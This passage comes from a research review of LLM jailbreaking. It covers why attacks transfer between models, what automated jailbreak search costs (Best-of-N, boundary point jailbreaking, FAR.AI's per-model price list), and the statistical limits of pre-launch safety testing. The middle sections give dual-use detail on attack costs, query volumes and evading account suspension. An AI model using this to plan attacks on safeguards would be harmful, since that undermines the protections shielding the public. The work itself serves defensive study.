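where φ(x) is its internal representation of x and w turns that into an output. The second uses a rotated version of φ(x) and a matching version of w. Any change to the input affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function. A change δ made directly to the representation adds w · δ to the first output but w · (Qδ) to the second, where Q is the rotation. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the attack adds 1 to the first output and nothing to the second.

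With a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is only about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, and it can go in either direction. For a representation with 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They optimised soft prompts, which are continuous numbers fed into a model in place of tokens. These almost never worked on other language models of the same width, but they often worked on differently fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Text suffixes transferred between models that read both text and images, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

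This helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues had so little success transferring image jailbreaks between models. In the models they attacked, an adapter converts a picture into activations for the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that different adapters produce very dissimilar activations, but that an attack did transfer when they optimised it on the adapter's output.

A high score on one similarity measure doesn't guarantee transfer. Some unrelated language models scored 0.99 on one standard measure, as high as the fine-tuned versions, but below 0.05 on another that requires the individual numbers to line up. The theory also leaves the main question about text open, because real chat models compute different functions and differ most clearly in what they refuse.

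### Learning from another model's replies

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher. Angell and colleagues used it to make models from different families more similar. In each of three experiments, they trained the student on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them, and used none of the teacher's replies to such requests.

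Similarity rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain. After the distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked more often on the teacher than before. This held for both the fixed collection of jailbreaks and GCG suffixes optimised on the student.

This experiment is the best causal evidence for any of the four explanations, because the researchers changed the relationship between two models and saw transfer rise. It also counts against explaining transfer by refusal training alone, since the student never copied the teacher's refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. However, distillation also changes a model's style and how it follows instructions, and transfer did not closely follow similarity during training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that distillation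 increases transfer than that it does so by making the models' representations more similar.

### Can the explanations account for the failures?

Distillation could explain why suffixes found using Vicuna succeeded so often on GPT-3.5. But the suffixes also worked on many requests to PaLM 2, whose replies Vicuna had not been trained to imitate, so distillation can't be the only cause.

Differences in the suffix push needed to break each model may explain why attacks transfer more easily from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. Similarity alone can't explain this, because two models are equally similar in both directions. Suppose one model stops refusing after a push of 10 and a better-defended one after a push of 25. A suffix with a push of 12 breaks only the first, but any suffix strong enough to break the second also breaks the first. This explanation assumes that a suffix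 pushes both models by similar amounts, which requires their representations to be somewhat similar. Ball and colleagues' results for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen fit this explanation, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

Refusal training also plausibly explains why attacks fail on newer versions of a model, such as GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's representations may still resemble those of earlier versions, but the attacks did not have the same effect on it. Refusal explains less about prompt injection, because an agent may follow a planted instruction that it would have no reason to refuse from its user.

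The explanation that attacks transfer because models share brittle features is the hardest to test. Wertheizer and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) that links overlapping training data to both similar representations and transfer. Both this explanation and the representation explanation predict that link. Telling them apart would require models trained on deliberately different data but given the same safety training.

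Most of the detailed evidence comes from GCG, whose loss rewards an affirmative opening and so favours suffixes that suppress refusals. Readable attacks may work differently. The handwritten jailbreak in the attention study had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes, and on Llama 3, *AnchorRep*'s defence lowered the success rate of TAP's readable prompts only from 50% to 42%. Angell and colleagues covered more kinds of attack, but their main result is a correlation.

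The models studied are also small, open, or both. Outsiders can see whether an attack transfers to GPT or Claude, but they can't test these explanations there because they can't measure the activations of closed models. The explanations are also harder to apply to models that reason before answering. Ball and colleagues measured activations at the end of the request, and these models' reasoning can still lead to a refusal after that point.

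## How much time and money does automated search save an attacker?

When an attack doesn't transfer to a well-defended model, the attacker has to search for one on that model directly. A program can save time and money in two ways. It can send prompts much faster than a person can write them, and it can learn from failed prompts so that it needs fewer attempts. The first saving can be estimated with simple arithmetic, but the second depends on the method and the target.

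### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ means that an even chance of at least one success takes

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 / p

attempts. With p = 0.001, that is 693. A person who writes and checks 20 prompts an hour needs about 35 hours for this, and a program that sends 1,000 a minute needs 42 seconds. If p is one in a million, the person needs about 17 years of full-time work and the program less than 12 hours.

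The person and the program need the same number of queries. Speed saves working time, but it doesn't reduce query fees or help someone whose account closes after 50 refusals.

The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts, points out that they can differ only through random changes to the prompt or randomness in the target or its defences. If a program sends an identical prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply, it has effectively made one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

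### Why success rises slowly in Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an attack succeeds when a harmful request is sent repeatedly, with random changes to its characters each time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending each of 159 harmful requests once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% of them. With 100 altered versions of each request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 versions cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Both models date from 2024. The researchers checked every flagged reply by hand, but they counted a reply as a success even if it was incomplete.

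If all the requests had been equally hard, the 41% success rate on Claude after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5%, and the rate would have reached 99.5% after 1,000 attempts. It was only 78% after 10,000 because some requests are far harder than others. The table shows the effect with invented numbers. In the mixed set, a quarter of the requests have a p of 10%, and the other quarters have 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

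| Attempts per request | Success if p is 1% for every request | Success on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 91% |

After n attempts, the program has broken nearly all the requests whose p is well above 1/n and hardly any of those whose p is well below it, so the share still unbroken is roughly the share with p below 1/n. If that share shrinks in proportion to pᵇ as p gets smaller, the failure rate falls as a power law, in proportion to n⁻ᵇ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in data on jailbreaks and mathematics problems. Failure on any single request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over requests followed a power law because a long tail of requests had very low p.

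Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

−log S = a · n⁻ᵇ

where S is the success rate. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, imply that b is about 0.28. By that formula, ten times as many attempts again would raise success from 78% to only about 88%. The researchers also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text prompts, the average error was 4.4 percentage points.

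The power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success rates don't follow one exactly. It also finds that the small number of requests in the test sets could explain why an earlier report found success eventually rising faster than the power law predicts. Success in the mixed set above also eventually rises faster than a power law. After 10,000 attempts, almost all the remaining requests are from the hardest quarter, which all have the same p, so the failure rate falls exponentially from then on.

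With 500 attempts per request, making random changes to the prompt gave a success rate on three models 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending the original request. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, only about one in five replies was harmful.

### Searches that learn from failure

Guided search saves attempts when the response to a failed prompt shows whether it came closer than the last one. Similarly, a thief may have to try all 10,000 settings of a lock with four ten-digit wheels, but 40 tries are enough if each wheel clicks at the right digit. With such feedback, the probability of success changes during the search, so neither the formula for independent attempts nor the power law applies.

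The savings can be large, as Red-TTT's 17-fold advantage on Llama-3-8B showed, but only if the attacker can use the feedback. PAIR and TAP apparently couldn't use it in the same tests. A better starting point also helps. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274, a 22-fold reduction (the paper reports 28-fold).

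Guided search also makes forecasts from early results less reliable. A search may spend most of its queries on prompts that fail on the real request, then succeed quickly. A developer who fitted a curve to the first 1,000 queries would see no successes and have no warning.

### FAR.AI's price list

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak on four leading closed models. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

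The test covered 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Running every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the test in three stages.

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain.
2. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others from that domain.
3. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and called it universal if it worked on at least 75%.

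The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The cost is for the random search only.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

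The averages divide all the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 on Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one, with a discount for near-duplicates:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The cost per domain by this method was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. Estimates vary considerably with the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyber requests to Grok, compared with $206 by the more careful estimate.

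Testing on a few requests first saves a lot of money. Running the full test on every combination would cost an attacker $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a working combination of attack building blocks would cost more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount the researchers spent on either model. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations work, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success about 19 times in 20. An attacker would then need more than 330 attempts on average, at an estimated cost of more than $14,200. The same bound appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it doesn't show which of the four models is harder to attack there. It applies only to random combinations of these building blocks, and a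 different kind of attack could cost much less.

The expert's knowledge greatly reduced the number of combinations needed to find a universal jailbreak. On Grok, random search needed about 16 combinations for each one and the expert needed 1.3. On Gemini, the figures were 56 and 2.2. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, because the success rates of the two sets of combinations had a correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. A newer version of a model isn't always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, although the expert's combinations no longer worked on biology in 4.5.

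All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the labour of building it. The automatic judges missed 24% of the real successes in a human-labelled sample, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher. The test checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out methods that revise a prompt after seeing the target's response, including GCG and boundary point jailbreaking, because repeating such searches across the whole test would have been too expensive.

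### GPT-5.6 Sol under adaptive attack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several rounds of adaptive attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards between rounds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

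The institute had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, it knew the exact wording of the policy, and it could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI had worked to repair the specific jailbreaks the institute had found by the time it launched the model, and FAR.AI tested the launched version a few days later. The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resists known tricks in random combinations, but the institute's experts could find new ones quickly with inside information, and they expect further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Neither test shows how long an expert without that information would need to find one.

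OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

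The system card doesn't provide enough information to tell whether people with a few hours did better than an enormous automated search. It omits the institute's success rate on CyberGym and how much of the institute's work was automated, and the safeguards changed between tests. The OpenAI search does show that developers can spend far more on automated attacks before a launch than most attackers could afford afterwards.

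### Boundary point jailbreaking and 3,700 human hours

Boundary point jailbreaking, which UK AISI announced in February 2026, found universal jailbreaks for two sets of safeguards on biological weapons. The automated search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against GPT-5's input classifier.

In an earlier public test of a version of the Constitutional Classifiers, people spent about 3,700 hours trying to do the same, with a reward of up to $15,000 for success. According to Davies and colleagues, the participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the system and found one universal jailbreak.

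The program used about twice as many queries as the people did. It won because each query cost a twentieth of a cent and took no human time, whereas the people managed about 80 an hour. At that rate, 660,000 queries would have taken them more than 8,000 hours. Speed alone wasn't enough, though. In a trial against a much simpler classifier, the guided search finished in 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while a search that tried random text never succeeded.

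The attack also worked better against GPT-5's classifier than against Anthropic's. The researchers scored answers by the share of specific technical details they contained, leaving out empty replies. The average score rose from 0% to 75.6% against GPT-5's classifier. Against Anthropic's, it rose to 25.5%, or to 68% when the attackers also used simple methods such as asking again.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* includes caveats that make the low prices look less alarming. The $330 pays for only the final search, and the method took months to develop. The search attacked only the classifier, and Davies and colleagues used a human-written jailbreak to get past the refusals of the model behind it. They also didn't test classifiers whose decisions vary a lot from one try to the next.

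The accounts were exempt from suspension too. The search triggers a very large number of flags, and UK AISI expects that ordinary accounts would probably be closed. If a provider flagged half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which could easily cost more than the queries. The institute therefore recommends batch-level monitoring. Both companies have since developed measures against the method, so the cost of repeating the attack today is unknown.

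### Expert hours on successive models

UK AISI also records how long its own experts take to break each model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who led the boundary point work, compared two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break because a public attack the team already knew worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

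| Model | Time to find a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 10 minutes | The team used a known public attack |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Over 7 hours | No details given |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Cyber requests, including tasks for agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often "within hours" | Cyber requests, with inside information about the safeguards |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from a report in The Decoder, a technology news site. The rows don't establish a trend because the domain and the attackers' access differ, possibly even between the first two. Davies calls time a rough measure, and he doesn't say how many people worked on each model. The attackers also improved over the same period, so the defences could have become stronger even if the time needed to break them stayed the same.

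The time needed to break a model can vary as much within a single year as it does between models. Davies says one model took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the improvements mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards and sees little sign that models become harder to break just by becoming more capable. At the time of the talk, his team had broken every model it had tested.

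The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model by hand limits how much an attacker can save by automating the search. A program that finds a universal jailbreak in an hour saves six hours if the expert would need seven, but saves nothing if the expert would need only ten minutes.

### People and programs on the same tasks

Programs generally do better than people in direct comparisons. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared their success rates on security challenges that both attempted. Automated approaches did better on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea.

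The solving times reported in *AIRTBench* (2025) probably greatly overstate how much faster AI agents work than people. One of its easier challenges took people 41.6 hours on average, while AI agents that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes, which would make them at least 1,700 times as fast. But people averaged 2,099 and 2,440 hours on two harder challenges, and 2,440 hours is more than 100 days without sleep. These averages must mostly reflect the time that passed between opening a challenge and solving it, including nights, jobs and other challenges. Even so, an agent that finishes in a minute would still be well ahead of almost anyone.

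No agent solved either of those two hardest challenges, though some people did. Three frontier models each solved a third challenge, which took people an average of 1,297 hours, in one run out of ten. If the chance of success is 10% per run, an attacker who runs such an agent 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. More runs might not have helped the agents that never succeeded. These results date from early 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

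*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is hard to compare people and programs fairly. Open competitions attract many beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same attack, so the average human attempt is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Counting attempts is unfair to programs, because a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still find more weaknesses in less time. GPT-Red's comparison with human contestants avoided some of these problems by fixing the scenarios in advance, but it measured success, not the time or money each side spent.

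The work of FAR.AI's expert suggests that the division between human and automated attacks is partly artificial. The expert chose promising combinations, and a program did the rest, including sending hundreds of thousands of queries and scoring the replies. Together they found universal jailbreaks far more efficiently than random search did. Someone with the same ideas but no program would have needed months just to send the prompts.

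### Development costs and running costs

A price such as $58 or $330 covers one more run of a method that already exists. If developing the method costs D, each run costs r, and an attacker finds m jailbreaks with it, the average cost is

D/m + r

Automation is cheaper than an expert who charges h per jailbreak once the number of jailbreaks, m, exceeds D/(h − r), where D is the development cost and r is the cost of a run. Suppose D is $60,000 (six months of a researcher's time at $10,000 a month), r is $330, and an expert costs $100 an hour. Both wages are assumptions. The expert hours come from different systems, so they show only the range.

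| Expert time per jailbreak | Cost of the expert | Jailbreaks needed before automation is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $17 | Automation is never cheaper |
| 7 hours | $700 | 163 |
| 3,700 hours | $370,000 | 1 |

Few attackers want 163 universal jailbreaks, because one already gets a model to answer most requests in a domain. Developing a complicated method therefore makes sense mainly against the best defences, or for someone who has to break the same system repeatedly. If a provider repairs each jailbreak it discovers, the attacker has to pay for a new one each time, but doesn't have to pay for development again unless the repair also defeats the method.

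However, an attacker may be able to use a method that someone else has already developed. Best-of-N takes little effort to implement, and GCG has been public since 2023. If a published description reduced D to $10,000 in the example, automation would pay for itself after 28 jailbreaks at the seven-hour rate, instead of 163. UK AISI withheld parts of its algorithm for this reason. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, which suggests that the published paper alone isn't enough to make the attack cheap. Coding agents that write attack algorithms, such as those in *Claudini*, could also reduce development costs, but no experiment so far has measured how much expert time they replace.

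### Do real attackers use these tools?

Public evidence on this question is limited. Timm and colleagues list cases in which people reportedly misused AI models, including individuals who planned shootings and bombings, the terrorist group Boko Haram, and a state that carried out cyberattacks. They don't link any of these cases to automated prompt search. Davies and colleagues judge that capable attackers are "likely already exploring similar approaches" to boundary point jailbreaking, but they cite no example.

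Attackers often have cheaper options. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try it on Grok 4.5, where a universal jailbreak costs about $58 with the right tools. FAR.AI also estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with a search engine. An expensive search is worthwhile only if the best-defended model offers something the others don't.

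Providers are best placed to know how common these tools are. A search like the one against Constitutional Classifiers sends hundreds of thousands of similar queries and triggers many flags, which should be visible in the provider's records even if the attacker never publishes anything. An attack developed on an open model would leave far fewer traces, because the provider would see only the finished prompt.

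## Do safety tests of a frozen model still hold once attackers search it?

A provider that tests a frozen model before launch has good reason to expect the results to last. For each input x, the model has a fixed probability distribution over replies, so the failure probability q(x) will be the same a year later if the system prompt, sampling settings and filters haven't changed. If 3 of 100,000 test prompts fail, about 3 in 100,000 prompts should fail in use. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same observation, that once training is over only a prompt can change how a model behaves.

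That last step assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Attackers who search for failures break this assumption without changing the model's weights.

### Which term changes

Let Dₜ(x) be the share of all inputs at time t that are equal to x. If each input either always fails or never does, the failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from Dₜ lies in the failure surface F:

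Rₜ = P(x ∈ F) = Σ Dₜ(x), summed over all x in F

If replies are random, each input counts in proportion to its failure probability:

Rₜ = Σ Dₜ(x) · q(x), summed over all x

The system is frozen, so only D changes with time, and F and q have no subscript t. Attackers can't add anything to F, but they can find prompts already in it and send them far more often than ordinary users would.

Suppose one ordinary prompt in ten million makes an assistant say a forbidden word. A test of 100,000 ordinary prompts has a 99% chance of producing no failure, so the assistant passes, is deployed, and handles ten million prompts a day. Someone then uses a search program to find a failing prompt and posts it online, and 1,000 people a day send it to the assistant.

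| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Daily failures from ordinary prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Daily failures from the shared prompt | 0 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that 100,000 prompts drawn from current traffic include a failure | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The failure rate has risen a thousandfold, but the assistant would still pass the original test 99% of the time. Even if the shared prompt worked on only one try in five, the failure rate would still be about 200 times the original.

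A guard model's score can depend heavily on the test prompts, even when its weights stay the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the novel prompts, which didn't come from public datasets. The model may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or the novel ones may have been harder. Either way, the higher figure would have been a poor forecast of its accuracy against attackers who write their own prompts.

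### A fixed target also helps the defender

The best reply to this argument is that the defender can search too, and can start first. Before launch, a developer has the weights, the gradients and the model's private reasoning, and faces no query fees or account suspensions. Because the weights don't change, engineers can reproduce a failure, resend the prompt 1,000 times to estimate q(x), and check whether a new filter blocks it. If the model changed every week, much of this work would be out of date before anyone could use it.

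A fixed target also lets the developer measure how hard an attack is to find, by running the same search many times and recording how many queries each run needs. NIST recommended in June 2026 that defenders constantly look for new adversarial prompts, with the aim of making the next one take more resources to find than attackers have. That goal is more realistic than eliminating every failure, and a developer can test whether it has been met.

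One problem with relying on a safety test of a frozen model is that blocking the failures a search finds can leave thousands of others, as with GCG's suffixes for Llama 2. Retraining could remove more of them, but it would produce a new model with different failures, so the developer would have to search again.

The measured effort needed to break a model also applies only to the search program used in the test. If the model and the program both stay frozen, the distribution of effort stays the same. But attackers can switch to a better program at any time. For example, a developer who had measured only how long people took to break the Constitutional Classifiers would have greatly underestimated the threat from boundary point jailbreaking.

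### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose a test of n independent prompts produces no failure. The highest failure probability p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

After zero failures in n tries, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is familiar in medicine, where a trial may end without a single case of some side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

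*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight collections of safety prompts. In the table below, the smallest number is the size of the StrongREJECT collection, and 2,100 is the size of the largest collection reviewed. The formulas above give the remaining entries.

| Prompts tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
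|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Practically 0 |

A tester who wants less than a 5% chance of missing a true rate of 1 in 1,000 needs more than 2,995 prompts, which none of the eight collections has. For a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight collections have at least that many.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. In the forbidden-word example, a test of 100,000 ordinary prompts with no failures gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. This is correct for ordinary prompts, since the true rate is 300 times lower, but it does not apply when 1,000 people send a prompt that someone chose because it makes the model fail.

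The attempts in a guided search aren't independent, because each one depends on the earlier ones in its run. If a program makes ten runs of 10,000 attempts each and none succeeds, n is 10, not 100,000. Ten failed runs show only that another run of the same program, with the same budget, has less than a 26% chance of success. This bound doesn't apply to a longer run or a different program.

Developers' reports often don't contain the information needed for such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early document from each of several developers that reported a zero or near-zero result. OpenAI's figure came from repeated tries at one task, Anthropic's was a count of tasks with 30 tries at each, and Google's was a count of challenges with 5 to 30 tries at each, depending on complexity. None of these counts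 can simply serve as n. Even a reported 0% may include failures, because 4 failures in 1,000 round to 0%. The sample was too selective to show how common such reporting is.

A weak search can also produce a zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a family of defences for image classifiers appeared robust because of faulty evaluation. Researchers now expect such tests to include adaptive attacks, though even these don't catch every error. In the paper's own experiments, a guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on what text filled one of the guardrail's internal slots. The attack, the prompts and the judge were the same each time, so a stronger attack would not have revealed the problem.

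### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A test of 1,000 prompts can provide useful information about rare failures even if no reply is harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt came to producing a harmful reply and use the closest ones to predict what will happen with many more prompts.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a few shapes that the top end of a distribution can take. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each failure probability q to a score of −log(−log q). The assumption leads to a power law:

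−log Q(n) = c · n⁻ᵏ

They estimate c and k from the ten prompts with the highest scores. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-worst has a failure probability of e⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 9 million, and the worst has e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. Going from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% halves −log Q. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a failure probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst of 100,000 will have e⁻², or 13.5%. The test would probably have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that users will eventually send a prompt that fails about one time in seven.

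A few hundred replies are too few to measure a probability of 1 in 9 million, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances, then tried to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions from samples of 100 to 1,000 questions. They tested two Claude models and their base versions.

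The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors are less serious than they sound.

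A smaller experiment sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply containing a keyword for the substance as a failure. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce failures in more than half of its replies. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that was 10 to 100 times as expensive. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly in 79% of cases. Such forecasts could therefore give a defender modest help in deciding where to search.

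Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and corrects for the difference between the two. If the unsafe version says "blue" in half its replies, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the real model's probability of saying "blue" is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper estimates failure probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, when ordinary sampling would probably produce no failures. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues use 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66, versus 12.04 for a baseline.

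These methods handle scale well. A service that receives a billion prompts will encounter failures that a test of 1,000 misses, even if Dₜ never changes, and a developer can estimate how many. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. The estimate from the unsafe version applies to a prompt that the tester already has, and the forecast by Feng and colleagues applies to repeated sampling. None of the three methods can predict when someone will invent a new kind of attack.

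As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest that providers keep measuring after launch. If the highest failure probability in current traffic rises faster than forecast, the provider has evidence that Dₜ is changing, possibly before the first harmful reply.

### Proofs that a jailbreak exists

Some researchers argue that testing can never establish safety because a successful attack must exist. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

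P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved part and α is its weight before the model reads a prompt. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes a belief. Suppose an assistant's rude part has a weight of one in a million, and every sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the rude part as under the polite one. After six sentences, the reply is about equally likely to come from either part, and after eight, the chance that it comes from the rude part is about 99%.

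In general, a prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour score, which runs from −1 to 1, to within ε of the ill-behaved part's level or below, and its length in sentences is at most about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two parts. Training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only log(1,000)/β to this length. So does generating 1,000 replies and letting a perfect judge pick the best-behaved one. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives between one and seven sentences.

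The result assumes that the ill-behaved part has some weight left, behaves badly whatever the prompt, and remains distinguishable from the other part however long the prompt gets. The theorem also treats the prompt as text that the model could have written itself. This is doubtful for a chat model that has learned to refuse messages that look harmful, since more harmful text might make it more cautious. Even so, the method worked on Llama 2 13B, which has refusal training, after about three sentences. But that test measured whether the model expressed disagreeable attitudes, which are much easier to bring out than accurate technical help. The theory also scores only the next sentence of the reply.

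In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) instead argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns a checker, meaning any set of guardrails that verifies statements about forbidden prompts.

1. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so for some forbidden prompt x it is true that no program of n bits or less outputs x.
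3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for some x. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one, and output that x.
4. Such a program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement that it has just proved.

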